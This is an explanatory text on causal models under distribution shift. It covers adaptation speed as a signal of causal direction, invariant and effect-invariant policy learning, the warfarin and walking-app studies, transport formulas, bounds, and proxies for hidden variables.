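If only one mechanism changes, a model with the right causal structure should need little new data to adapt. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed using this to discover the causal structure. They train models with different causal directions, shift the distribution, and favor the model that adapts fastest.

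One test of independent causal mechanisms compared two models of a cause A and an effect B, each with N possible values. The causal model stores P(A) and P(B | A), and the anticausal model stores P(B) and P(A | B). With plenty of training data, the two fit equally well. When P(A) then changes, the causal model needs to re-estimate only the N − 1 parameters of P(A), while the anticausal model needs to re-estimate both its factors, which have N² − 1 parameters in total. In 10,000 simulated runs with N = 10, where these counts are 9 and 99, the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples after the change and vanished with enough data.

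All these shifts were in the cause. Bengio and colleagues expected a smaller advantage if P(B | A) changed instead. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2021; preprint 2020) found that the advantage can reverse in that case.

Both models adapt by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each example. Standard guarantees for this method depend mainly on the squared distance between the starting parameters and the best new ones. The number of parameters that change affects these guarantees only through its effect on that distance. Le Priol and colleagues prove that when the distribution of a cause with K possible values shifts, the squared distance is at least K times larger for the anticausal model than for the causal model.

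For a shift in the effect, they consider the case where the effect takes a new distribution regardless of the cause. As an example, suppose a cause and an effect are each present in half of all cases, and the effect occurs in 60% of cases with the cause and 40% without it. The table lists every probability that has to change in each model. The distance is the sum of squared changes in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and is proportional to the measure in the proof.

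| Shift | Causal model | Distance | Anticausal model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause present in 90% of cases | 50% → 90% | 4.8 | 50% → 58%, 60% → 93%, 40% → 86% | 9.8 |
| Effect present in 90% of cases, whatever the cause | 60% → 90%, 40% → 90% | 10.0 | 50% → 90%, 60% → 50%, 40% → 50% | 5.2 |

In the second row, the causal model has fewer probabilities to change, but they have to change more. It stores a separate distribution of the effect for each of the K values of the cause, and all K distributions need a large change to reach 90%. The anticausal model stores the overall distribution of the effect once, so it needs only one such change. Its other entries only have to return to the distribution of the cause, which has not changed and was already close to them.

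Simulations with K = 20 gave the same result. When Le Priol and colleagues drew the original mechanisms uniformly at random, the causal model adapted faster after shifts in the cause, and the anticausal model adapted faster after shifts in the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it adapted faster on average when both kinds of shift were equally common. With sparser mechanisms or normally distributed variables, the causal model had a slight advantage after shifts in the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after shifts in the effect.

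These results are consistent with the ICM principle, because exactly one mechanism changes in every simulation. But fast adaptation does not show that a model has the correct causal direction, unless one knows that most shifts affect causes. *Evolving Causal Regulatory Networks (ECR-Net)* (2026) still describes adaptation speed as a signal for recovering the correct structure. The causal model is also slow partly because the nature of the shift is unknown. Someone who knew that the effect no longer depended on the cause could estimate one new distribution from all the new cases, instead of K distributions, each from a fraction of the cases.

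### When mechanisms change together

When mechanisms do not appear independent, changing one real process may have altered another, which would contradict the principle. Alternatively, the recorded variables may combine several processes or omit one.

The most damaging case for a policy is a change in the outcome's own mechanism, as when patients develop resistance to a drug, an example from Barboza and colleagues. The principle allows any mechanism to change, so it permits this one. But the first premise fails, and so do methods that rely on it. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that invariant causal prediction, a way of finding the causes of a target from several environments, requires that nothing intervenes on the target's mechanism.

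Measuring better variables sometimes helps, as recording carrier status would in the dosing example. If a laboratory can measure resistance, the response to the drug at a given level of resistance may be stable. But old data cannot show how the drug will perform against a form of resistance that nobody has seen before. A policy may still work if the change does not alter the effect of the action.

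Several mechanisms may also change at once. A new hospital can have different patients, a different laboratory and different nursing routines. This contradicts sparse mechanism shift but not the ICM principle, as long as changing only the laboratory would have left the other mechanisms unchanged. The effect on a policy depends on how many mechanisms it relies on. If it relies on three, and each has an independent 5% chance of changing, the probability that none changes is 0.95³, or about 86%. If each has a 50% chance, that probability is 12.5%.

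Changes may also share a cause. A hospital merger might bring in a new analyser and a new treatment guideline on the same day. Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) note that both P(cause) and P(effect | cause) change when data sets differ in a common cause of the two variables. The variables are badly chosen in this case, and recording the common cause, such as the merger, lets the model treat many changes as one. If the three mechanisms in the calculation above always changed together, with a 5% chance, the policy could rely on all of them 95% of the time and on none of them otherwise.

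Selection into the data can make unchanged mechanisms look different. Suppose half of all patients have a risk factor, and a complication occurs in 60% of patients with it and 20% of patients without it. One hospital records everyone. Another has identical patients but records all those with the complication and only half of the others. In its records, 57% of patients have the risk factor, and the complication rates are 75% with it and 33% without it. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) shows that a change in the selection rule generally alters the apparent mechanisms of all the variables upstream of selection.

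The principle still holds for the patients, and the error is leaving the recording process out of the model. Adding that process is harder than adding an ordinary variable because it requires information about patients missing from the records.

Hidden variables have a similar effect, as in the single-drug example with unrecorded carriers in hospitals A and B. When a hidden variable affects several recorded ones, their mechanisms can all seem to change at once. For instance, if the gene variant slowed the clearance of two drugs, the response to both would differ between the hospitals. In such cases the principle fails for the recorded variables, although it still holds for the full set.

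Nanavati and colleagues use shifts in apparent mechanisms to distinguish a hidden common cause from selection. A shift in a hidden common cause changes the apparent mechanisms of its direct effects only, whereas a shift in selection also changes those further upstream. In a case study of cell-signalling data, their method correctly told the two apart. However, it assumes that the true mechanisms shift rarely and independently of one another. Under that assumption, joint shifts always count as evidence of a hidden variable or of selection, and never as evidence against the principle of independent mechanisms. This defence works against almost any data, so the principle's success in explaining past shifts is weak support for relying on it in the next environment.

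The clearest violation occurs when people respond to the change. Suppose a government cuts unemployment benefits, and a bank wants to keep using its lending rule. The cut is exogenous from the bank's point of view. If workers react by saving more and borrowing only when they are desperate, the change in the benefit rule also changes the relation between income and repayment. Among the variables the bank records, a change in one mechanism has then altered another, which the principle rules out. Lucas would look for stability in people's preferences and in how they form expectations. A model at that level might again have mechanisms that change separately, but the bank would have to estimate its customers' expectations, which its loan records do not include.

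## Policies built on relations that stay the same

The principle of independent causal mechanisms allows any mechanism to change, so a decision-maker cannot use it to determine which parts of a model to trust in a new hospital. If data from several hospitals show that some features predict the result of each dose in the same way in all of them, a policy can rely on those features and ignore the rest. This does not require a full causal model, but the decision-maker must assume that relations that have been stable so far will stay stable.

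In *Causality and Distribution Shift*, Thams (2022) acknowledges how much depends on the assumption that causal relations stay the same. A drug may have roughly the same effect in two health systems even if their doctors give it to very different patients. Thams finds it appealing to believe that causal effects, even if not perfectly stable, are more stable than this kind of confounding.

### Invariance for decisions

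For prediction, a set of features is invariant if the outcome has the same distribution given those features in every environment. This definition doesn't carry over directly to decisions, because the outcome also depends on the action, and the action depends on the policy. Suppose that, for a given dose, a patient's weight predicts the outcome in the same way everywhere. If doctors choose doses from a laboratory reading that means different things in different hospitals, patients of the same weight will get different doses in each hospital. Outcomes given weight will then differ too, and weight will look like an unstable predictor only because of how the doctors chose doses.

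Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore define invariance for policies that use only the features in S. They take the graph with the environment node e and delete the arrows into the action A from all features outside S. S is invariant if conditioning on it blocks every path from e to the reward R in this reduced graph. In their model, e can change recorded features and hidden variables but never the reward mechanism, so they assume part of the first premise.

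As an example, suppose hospitals record three features, and a hidden variable U, the speed at which a patient clears the drug, also affects the reward:

- X₁ is a reading of U by the local laboratory, and each laboratory has its own method.
- X₂ is the patient's weight, which affects the reward directly and has a different average in each hospital.
- X₃ is a reading of U by a central laboratory that serves all the hospitals.

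| Features the policy uses | Open path from e to R | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | e → X₂ → R | No |
| X₂ | None | Yes |
| X₃ | e → X₂ → R | No |
| X₂ and X₃ | None | Yes |
| Any set containing X₁ | e → X₁ ← U → R | No |

A policy can safely use X₃, even though it is only a sign of U and does not cause the reward, because X₃ arises in the same way in every hospital. In the numerical bandit, adding a stable reading like X₃, as noisy as X₁ was in training, would raise the X₂ rule's value from 0.80 to 0.98 in every environment.

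In some problems no set is invariant. Hospitals A and B differ in their share of unrecorded carriers, so the graph contains the path e → U → R, and no recorded feature can block it. With enough data, Saengkyongam and colleagues' algorithm would return no policy for these two hospitals.

### What the best invariant policy guarantees

If a policy uses only an invariant set of features, its average reward for patients with given values of those features is the same in every environment. The best action for those patients is therefore also the same, so the decision-maker can learn it from old environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues derive two guarantees from this.

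The first is that in every environment the best invariant policy does at least as well as any policy that takes the same action in every context. Suppose that in every hospital the standard dose scores 0.3 higher than the reduced dose for younger patients and 0.2 lower for older ones. If a share p of patients are older, giving everyone the standard dose scores 0.3(1 − p) − 0.2p higher on average than giving everyone the reduced dose. Choosing by age, with the standard dose for younger patients and the reduced dose for older ones, scores 0.3(1 − p) higher than giving everyone the reduced dose, which is at least as good as either uniform policy for any p. At p = 0.6 the uniform policies tie and choosing by age beats both by 0.12. In a hospital with only younger patients, choosing by age does exactly as well as giving everyone the standard dose.

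Flat regression has no such guarantee. In the numerical bandit, always taking the same action earns 0, and the flat rule earned less once g fell below −2. But the invariant policy's guarantee is only relative to policies that ignore context, and a policy that uses unstable features may still do better than both.

The second guarantee is that the best invariant policy has the highest worst-case value of any policy, invariant or not. This requires that for every environment there is another with the same distribution of recorded features, in which unstable features such as X₁ are unrelated to the hidden variables that otherwise confound them. A policy that relies on X₁ has no advantage in that second environment, and its worst-case value cannot be higher than its value there.

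The condition that the features have the same distribution matters because the invariant policy's value also depends on the mix of patients. Its worst environment might be a hospital where most patients are hard to treat. If X₁ were always informative in such hospitals, a policy that used X₁ could do better there and have a higher worst-case value.

The assumption holds if environments can alter the unstable features in any way. It fails if X₁ always stays partly informative, as it did when g had to lie between 0.5 and 2 and dropping X₁ was a mistake. Deciding whether the second guarantee applies therefore requires a judgement about future environments.

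This guarantee also requires every hidden variable to affect the reward directly. Otherwise, two invariant sets can exist that cannot be combined into a larger invariant set. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example with four features in which {X₁, X₄} and {X₂, X₃} are both invariant but no set of three is. The pair that does better in the training hospitals may then do worse in a new hospital. The first guarantee still holds in that case.

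Both guarantees assume that every combination of feature values can occur in every environment. A policy learned from hospitals that treat only adults therefore has neither guarantee in a hospital that also treats children.

### When nothing relevant is hidden

Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that ordinary policy learning on pooled data is already optimal when there are no hidden variables, which limits the case for causal methods.

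Let Q(x, a) be the average reward of action a for patients with recorded features x. If those features account for every effect of the environment on the reward, Q is the same function in every environment. A policy's value can still differ between hospitals, because some have sicker patients, but the action with the highest Q for a given x does not change. Choosing that action therefore has zero regret in every hospital, not only in the worst one, and no causal method using the same features can improve on it. Unlimited data from a single hospital would be enough to find this policy, and pooling data from several hospitals only makes the estimate more precise.

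The result also holds when a hidden variable affects only the reward and has the same distribution in every environment. It holds too when a hidden cause of the reward has only stable recorded proxies, such as X₃. Pooling fails when environments alter a recorded proxy of a hidden cause or the hidden cause itself.

If doctors in the old data never gave the reduced dose to frail patients, neither pooling the data nor testing for invariance can show how frail patients respond to it.

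### Testing invariance on data from another policy

So far the graph has been known, but in practice the decision-maker has to find invariant sets from data. The data come from an old policy that may have used unstable features, so comparing outcomes between hospitals directly can make a good set look bad, as in the example of patients' weight. Saengkyongam and colleagues get around this by resampling the old data so that they look as if a different policy had produced them:

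1. Pick a set S and a test policy that uses only S. Under their assumptions one test policy is enough, because invariance under one such policy implies invariance under all of them.
2. Give each record a weight equal to the probability of its action under the test policy divided by the probability under the old policy.
3. In each environment, draw a smaller sample in which records with higher weights are more likely to appear.
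4. Pool the samples, regress the reward on S, and check whether the regression's errors have the same average in every environment.
5. Reject S if the errors differ by more than chance would explain. Otherwise keep it.

For example, suppose doctors gave the standard dose to 80% of patients with a high reading and 20% of patients with a low one, and the test policy is a coin flip. A patient with a high reading who got the standard dose has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and one who got the reduced dose has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In the new sample, about half of the patients with high readings got the standard dose, as did about half of those with low readings, so the dose no longer depends on the reading.

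After testing all the sets, the algorithm fits the best policy for each set it kept and returns the policy with the highest estimated reward. With 10 features there are 1,024 sets to test, and with 30 there are more than a billion. For larger problems, Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest first discarding features that do not predict the reward, or adding and removing features one at a time.

Resampling discards much of the data. The proof that the test has the right error rate requires the size of the new sample to grow more slowly than the square root of the size of the old one. The version of the method in Thams's thesis uses the square root itself, so 10,000 hospital records become a sample of 100. The later version of the paper picks the size with a heuristic.

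In simulations with 1,000 to 81,000 records, each repeated 500 times, the test usually kept the one invariant set. It kept the three other sets less often as the number of records grew. For the same total number of records, it detected instability better when the records came from more environments.

The test treats a set as invariant until the data show otherwise, so it will keep unstable sets when there are few records or the environments are similar. For someone about to use the policy in a new hospital, keeping an unstable set is more dangerous than rejecting a stable one.

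### The warfarin study

Saengkyongam and colleagues tried the method on records of about 5,700 warfarin patients from 21 research groups on four continents. The records did not include the continent, so the researchers clustered the groups into four environments by the racial makeup of their patients. They kept the ten features that best predicted the right dose: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic.

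The records give the right dose for each patient, so the researchers could score any policy. The action was a low, medium or high dose range, and the reward depended on how far the range's median was from the patient's right dose. For training data, the researchers simulated a doctor who chose the dose based on body mass index alone, with some randomness, and they hid the rewards of the doses not chosen.

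They then trained policies on three environments, tested them on the fourth, and repeated this for each environment in turn. They compared three methods:

- The invariant method considered the 20 feature sets with the highest p-values in the invariance test, and kept the three with the highest estimated reward.
- The predictive method kept the three sets with the highest estimated reward without testing for invariance.
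- The third method used all ten features.

The invariant method did about as well as the others on these data. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the environments may not have differed much. Another possible reason, based on their theorem about pooling, is that the recorded features accounted for most of the differences between the environments. The features included race and two genetic factors, and the environments were clusters by racial makeup.

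The result shows that testing for invariance had little downside here, but it revealed little about causes. A version of the test for finding causal ancestors of the reward identified no individual feature at the 5% level, which can happen when features are highly correlated. It supported only the weaker conclusion that at least one of race and VKORC1 (one of the two genetic factors) is a causal ancestor.

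The invariant method pulled ahead in most environments only after the researchers replaced the two genetic factors with an unstable predictor. They made this predictor by regressing the right dose on the genetic factors, multiplying the coefficients by a different number in each environment, and giving the resulting score to the learner as an ordinary feature. The simulated doctor now used both this score and body mass index.

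In this version the invariant method nearly matched an "oracle" variant that was given the feature to avoid, except in environment 3, where the invariant method failed to drop the planted predictor. Saengkyongam and colleagues think the predictor's relation to the reward may not have varied enough among the other three environments for the test to detect it.

That failure matters more than its occurrence in only one of four environments might suggest. The method missed a predictor that was unstable by design, even with thousands of patients, because the training environments happened to be too similar. A hospital using the method would have no oracle to reveal the mistake.

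Even so, among feature sets that earned similar rewards in training, those with higher p-values tended to earn more in the test environment, most clearly in environment 4. Ranking sets by how stable they look may therefore be more useful than sorting them into stable and unstable.

### When only the effect of the action is stable

Full invariance requires the whole distribution of the reward, given S and the action, to be the same everywhere. A policy needs less than that, as in the earlier case where every patient did ten points worse under either dose and the better dose stayed the same. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, turn this into a condition one can test. A set S is *effect-invariant* if the average effect of the action, given the features in S, is the same in every environment. Equivalently, the average outcome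 of action t in environment e is a sum of two parts:

E[Y | X_S = x] = ψ(x, t) + ν(x, e)

Only the first part depends on the action, and only the second depends on the environment, so the best action stays the same however the second part changes.

In their main example, e is 1 or −1, U is hidden, X = eU + noise, and T is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else. The outcome is

Y = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + noise

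The noise terms and U are standard normal, so E[U | X = x] = ex/2. The average outcome without treatment is then 2 + 1.5x in one environment and −2 + 0.5x in the other. Treatment adds 1 + x in both:

| | x = −2 | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, untreated | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| e = 1, treated | −2 | 3 | 8 |
| e = −1, untreated | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| e = −1, treated | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| Effect of treatment in both | −1 | 1 | 3 |

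The best rule based on X is to treat people with x above −1. Compared with treating nobody, it gains 1.20 on average in either environment, while treating everyone gains 1.00. No set of features is fully invariant because e affects the outcome directly, so a method that requires full invariance finds no policy. On a sample from this model, a test of full invariance gave a p-value of 0.01 and a test of effect-invariance gave 0.64.

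Flat regression on X and T can also give the right rule in this example, as long as people with the same x are equally likely to get treatment in both environments. The shift in outcomes then cancels out when comparing treated with untreated people. But suppose each environment has the same number of people with x = 0, and 20% of them get treatment where e = 1 and 80% where e = −1. Most treated people then come from the environment with worse outcomes. Their average outcome is −0.2, compared with 1.2 for untreated people. Flat regression would estimate that treatment lowers the outcome by 1.4, although treatment raises it by 1 in both environments. Comparing treated with untreated people within each environment avoids this error.

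A still weaker condition requires only that the *best action* be the same everywhere. Suppose two treatments succeed in 60% and 40% of cases in one hospital. If the rates are 50% and 30% in a second hospital, the effect is the same. If they are 30% and 20% in a third, the effect has halved but the best action has not changed. Effect-invariance implies that the best action is stable, but the reverse is not true.

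Saengkyongam and colleagues note that a stable best action is not enough for their guarantees. One difficulty is choosing between feature sets. Suppose one rule uses age and another uses weight, and each makes the best use of its feature in every hospital. Predicting which rule will perform better in a new hospital still requires knowing how large the effects are there.

Effect-invariance supplies the sizes of the treatment effects. Someone with the new patients' features, but not their outcomes, can average these effects over the patients to predict how much each rule will gain over a baseline treatment. The method does this for every effect-invariant set of features and uses the rule with the largest predicted gain.

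The resulting policy has guarantees like those for full invariance. In a new environment, it does at least as well as any policy that ignores context. Across environments with the same distribution of features, it also has the highest worst-case gain over the baseline, provided that the unstable features add nothing to the decision in at least one of them. This guarantee is about gains because outcomes can shift by any amount.

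Effect-invariance does not help with the dosing example. Carriers of the variant respond differently to the two doses, and their share differs between hospitals A and B, so the better dose differs too. If the variant reduced the success of both doses equally, the effect would be the same in both hospitals, and doctors could choose the dose without knowing who carries the variant. A hidden variable is therefore harmless if it changes only the level of the outcome, but if it alters the effect of the action, a shift in its distribution can change which action is best.

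### Testing for a stable effect

Saengkyongam and colleagues propose two tests. The first assumes that the effect is a linear function of the features. It fits a regression that lets the effect differ between environments, then tests whether the terms for these differences are all zero. Because the test adjusts for the old policy, it remains valid in large samples even if the regression models untreated outcomes poorly.

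The second test allows for nonlinear relations. It computes a number for each person. Among people with the same features, these numbers average to the treatment effect if either the model of outcomes or the model of who gets treated is correct. The test then checks whether that average differs between environments.

In simulations with two environments, three features and between 1,000 and 8,000 observations, only one feature set was effect-invariant. The linear and flexible tests both wrongly rejected it about 5% of the time, as intended, except that the linear test rejected it too often when the true effect was curved. Both rejected the unstable sets more often as the number of observations grew. The linear test rejected these sets more often than the flexible one when all relations were linear, but it lost much of this power when untreated outcomes followed a curve.

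### A study of walking suggestions

HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial with 37 adults, tested a phone app that encourages walking. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion for a short walk. Saengkyongam and colleagues treated each person as an environment and kept the 27 who had used the app, with an average of about 160 decisions each. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision.

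Four features could influence the effect of a suggestion: time of day, location, how often the person used the app, and how much their step count at that hour had varied over the past week. No set of these features passed the test of full invariance at the 5% level. Five sets passed the test of effect-invariance:

| Features | p-value |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.61 |
| Time of day, step variation | 0.58 |
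| Step variation | 0.53 |
| Time of day, location | 0.09 |
| Time of day, location, step variation | 0.08 |

Every set that included app use had a p-value near zero, so the relation between app use and the effect of a suggestion seems to vary from person to person. The two sets that included location barely passed, and more data might have ruled them out.

The researchers then left out one person at a time, learned a policy from the other 26, and compared it with a policy that used all four features. The trial was over, so they tested the policies on 1,000 decisions simulated from a regression fitted to the left-out person's records.

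The effect-invariant policy had a slightly higher average and median reward and did better for 17 of the 27 people. If the two policies were equally good, a count at least that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time. A test that also uses the size of each difference gave a p-value of 0.008, so the gains tended to be larger than the losses. However, the comparisons were not fully independent, because any two of the 27 policies shared nearly all their training data. The simulated people also responded to suggestions exactly as a linear model predicts.

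This is better evidence for invariance than the warfarin study because nobody added an unstable feature to the data. App use was a real feature that a developer might well have included, and the test flagged it as unstable. But the gain was small, and it has not yet been measured on people who receive the suggestions.

Dropping app use may also be unnecessary once a new person has used the app for a while. Saengkyongam and colleagues sketch an extension for a decision-maker who has a few outcomes from the new environment. It keeps the stable effect learned from earlier environments and uses the new outcomes only to estimate what the unstable features add. If the effects are linear, the decision-maker estimates one coefficient for each unstable feature and action instead of a whole new model. They do not test the extension in experiments.

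## Recomputing the policy when one mechanism changes

A decision-maker who knows something about the new environment can replace the mechanism that changed and solve for the best action again instead of settling for an invariant policy, as in the numerical bandit with a known g. In real problems, someone first has to work out which mechanism changed and then measure the new one, or at least bound it.

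### A drug that acts through an enzyme

Suppose a drug helps patients only by making their bodies produce an enzyme. Patients recover with probability 0.9 if they have the enzyme and 0.4 if they don't. The drug's side effects are as bad as a 0.2 drop in the probability of recovery. In the old population, 10% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients have the enzyme. In a new population the drug works less well, and only 30% of treated patients have the enzyme.

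| | Old population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme present, untreated | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Enzyme present, treated | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Recovery, untreated | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Recovery, treated | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Benefit of the drug | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Benefit minus cost | +0.15 | −0.10 |

Doctors should therefore treat in the old population but not in the new one. A flat regression of recovery on the drug, fitted to a randomised trial in the old population, gives an estimate of 0.35. A policy based on that estimate would still treat patients in the new population, with a regret of 0.10 per patient. If the enzyme is added as an input, the regression estimates no drug effect, because treated and untreated patients with the same enzyme status recover equally often. A policy based on this second regression would never treat anyone, which happens to be right in the new population but has a regret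 of 0.15 per patient in the old one.

The factorised model stores P(enzyme | drug) and P(recovery | enzyme) separately, and only P(enzyme | drug) has changed. The benefit of the drug is

(0.9 − 0.4) × [P(enzyme | treated) − P(enzyme | untreated)]

so treatment is worth its cost if it makes the enzyme more common by over 40 percentage points. To apply this rule in the new population, doctors need enzyme tests but no data on recovery. The tests may also be more informative. Suppose doctors know that untreated patients are the same as before, and they check 25 treated patients. If they test for the enzyme, they will make the wrong decision about 1.7% of the time. If they count recoveries instead, they will be wrong about 13% of the time, because the recovery rate has changed by only half as much as the enzyme rate.

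The calculation assumes that P(recovery | enzyme) is the same in both populations, that the drug affects recovery only through the enzyme, and that no hidden variable affects both the enzyme and recovery. Randomising the drug does not rule out such a variable, because nobody randomised the enzyme. If fitter patients produce more of the enzyme and would also recover more often without it, the gap between 0.9 and 0.4 overstates the enzyme's effect on recovery.

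The model can account for another route from the drug to recovery if the trial recorded the drug, the enzyme and recovery together. Suppose the drug also raised recovery from 0.4 to 0.6 among patients without the enzyme. The trial data would show this, and the model could store P(recovery | drug, enzyme) instead. The benefit in the new population would then be 0.24, enough to justify treatment.

But the trial could not show whether the enzyme causes recovery or is only a by-product. Suppose the drug starts an unrecorded process that causes recovery and also releases the enzyme. The old data would look exactly the same. If the only change in the new population is that patients release less of the enzyme, the benefit is still 0.35, and doctors who recompute the policy will withdraw a drug that works.

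### Finding out which mechanism changed

Suppose doctors in the new population see only that recovery among treated patients has fallen from 0.80 to 0.55. The drug may be producing less of the enzyme, as above, or the patients may be sicker, with recovery rates of 0.65 with the enzyme and 0.15 without it. If the patients are sicker, only 20% recover untreated, so treatment still raises the recovery rate by 0.35 and doctors should continue it. Stopping treatment because they wrongly blame the enzyme would lower expected utility by 0.15 per patient, and continuing it because they wrongly assume the patients are sicker would lower it by 0.10.

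With a factorised model, doctors can check each factor separately. If 30% of treated patients have the enzyme, the drug has weakened, but if 80% have it, something else is wrong. A monitor that tracks only the recovery rate would raise an alarm in both cases, and doctors couldn't tell from the alarm how to respond.

Checking factors can still mislead when the data come from ordinary care. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) note in *External Validity* that hidden common causes can make the relation between a treatment and an intermediate variable differ between populations, even when the treatment's effect on that variable is the same. If doctors in the new population give the drug mainly to patients who struggle to produce the enzyme, the drug will look weaker than it is. A small trial that randomises the drug and measures only the enzyme would avoid this.

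### Transport formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim generalize this reasoning into a method. To a causal graph, they add a square node pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the source and target populations. The result is a *selection diagram*, in which any variable without an arrow from a square node is assumed to have the same mechanism in both populations. An effect is *transportable* if experiments and observations in the source, together with observations in the target, determine it uniquely in every model that fits the diagram.

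In their simplest example, a trial in Los Angeles estimates a treatment's effect for each age group z, and New York has an older population. If only the age distribution differs, the effect in New York is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

where the star marks the new population. This is the same reweighting as in the dosing example, where hospital B's share of carriers was enough to calculate the expected reward of each dose.

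Suppose nobody recorded age, and z is instead a person's language skill, which depends on age but affects neither treatment nor recovery. If skills differ between the cities because New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles effect applies unchanged, but if they differ because New Yorkers are older, the effect may need adjusting. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so choosing the formula requires knowing why the cities differ.

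Another of their examples has the same structure as the drug and the enzyme, and the formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x)

The recovery rates come from the old trial, and the enzyme rates come from ordinary records of the new population. The formula holds even if the drug also affects recovery by other routes. It also holds if hidden variables affect both who takes the drug and who recovers, because the recovery rates come from an experiment. It does not hold if a hidden variable affects both the enzyme and recovery. Conditioning on the enzyme would then link the population to that variable, which is the collider problem described earlier, and the old recovery rates would no longer apply.

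For larger graphs, a valid formula is hard to find by inspection. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that returns one whenever it exists, and proves that an effect is not transportable exactly when the selection diagram contains a certain structure. The formulas also show which variables don't need to be measured. In one graph that Pearl and Bareinboim analyse, several variables don't need to be measured in either population.

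The procedure takes the selection diagram as given. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing one requires more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for a single population, because the analyst must also judge where the populations might differ. The formula can give a precise but wrong answer if the diagram has too few arrows, and the old experiments contribute nothing if it has an arrow into every variable.

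### Bounds when the data leave the effect open

An effect that is not transportable may still have useful bounds. Suppose 60% of a hospital's patients choose a drug, and 45% of all patients both choose it and recover. If everyone had to take it, the 60% would do as well as they do now, while anywhere from none to all of the other 40% might recover. The overall recovery rate would therefore be between 45% and 85%, whatever hidden variables affect the choice.

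Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, apply this argument to each factor of a causal model. They take each factor from a source environment that shares it, computing it exactly where possible and bounding it otherwise. They then combine the results into a range for each action's reward. In one example, the decision-maker can set two yes-or-no variables, A and B, in the new environment. The old experiments set only B, and the mechanism that produces A may have changed.

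| Action | Lower bound | True average reward | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B = 1 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Setting A = 1 and B = 0 earns at least 0.83, so the decision-maker can rule out the two actions with upper bounds of 0.79 and 0.80 without trying them. Setting only B = 1 is equally poor, but the decision-maker can't rule it out because its reward depends on the mechanism for A, and the old data give no usable information about that mechanism.

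Park and Lee then simulated a learner that tries actions and observes rewards for 10,000 rounds. Its total regret averaged 247.1 with all nine possible actions, 94.8 with the six above, selected using the causal graph, and 13.0 with the four that remained after applying the bounds. Part of the last improvement came from a better rule for deciding when to stop exploring. With that rule used in both cases, removing the two actions reduced regret from 38.1 to 13.0.

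Correct bounds do not always help. In another of their tasks, the bounds ruled out none of the three actions, and a learner that used the bounds on each action had a regret of 123.9, compared with 63.8 for one that ignored them. Regret fell to 55.4 only when the learner also used a ceiling on the best achievable reward, which came from experiments on variables that nobody can set in the new environment. (In the drug example, a laboratory that supplied the enzyme directly would establish such a ceiling: no drug that works only through the enzyme can raise recovery above 0.9.)

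In these simulations, the learner had exact probabilities from the source, and the source and target had the same parameters, although the learner did not know this. The simulations therefore measure the value of correct bounds, but not whether a learner can get correct bounds from limited data after a real shift.

A related approach is to calculate how wrong the transport assumption would have to be to change the decision. According to *Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023), if the source is a randomised experiment, the sign of an effect becomes uncertain once the allowed violation reaches half the estimated effect, since errors in the two arms can add up. For the drug in the new population, the estimated benefit is 0.10 below the cost, so errors of 0.05 in each arm could make treatment break even.

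*Combining BART and Principal Stratification to estimate the effect of intermediate variables* (2024) similarly checks the effect of family planning on women's employment in Nigeria and Senegal. It limits the ratio, in either direction, between an unrecorded trait's frequency in the target population and its frequency among source women with the same recorded features. Once the allowed ratio exceeds about 2 in Nigeria or 1.4 in Senegal, the data no longer rule out a zero effect. A trait shared by 30% of women in one population and 42% in the other already has a ratio of 1.4, though the paper calls such differences substantial.

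### Proxies for a hidden variable

In the dosing example, hospitals A and B differed in their share of carriers, which nobody recorded. A proxy for carrier status can solve this problem, although invariant features and a stable effect could not. In *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025) study cases where a hidden variable affects both the action and the outcome and has a different distribution in each environment. They record the proxy, the action and the outcome in several source environments, but only the proxy in the target.

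Suppose hospitals A and B assigned doses by coin flip and also gave every patient a cheap skin test that is related to carrier status. The test is positive for 24% of patients in A and 52% in B. In a new hospital C, it is positive for 45%. This is three quarters of the way from A to B, so the expected rewards in C should be too:

| | Positive tests | Standard dose | Reduced dose |
|---|---|---|---|
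| Hospital A | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Hospital B | 52% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Hospital C (inferred) | 45% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Hospital C should use the reduced dose. The calculation doesn't require outcomes from C, the identities of the carriers, or the accuracy of the test. It works because both the rate of positive tests and the average reward of each dose change linearly with the share of carriers.

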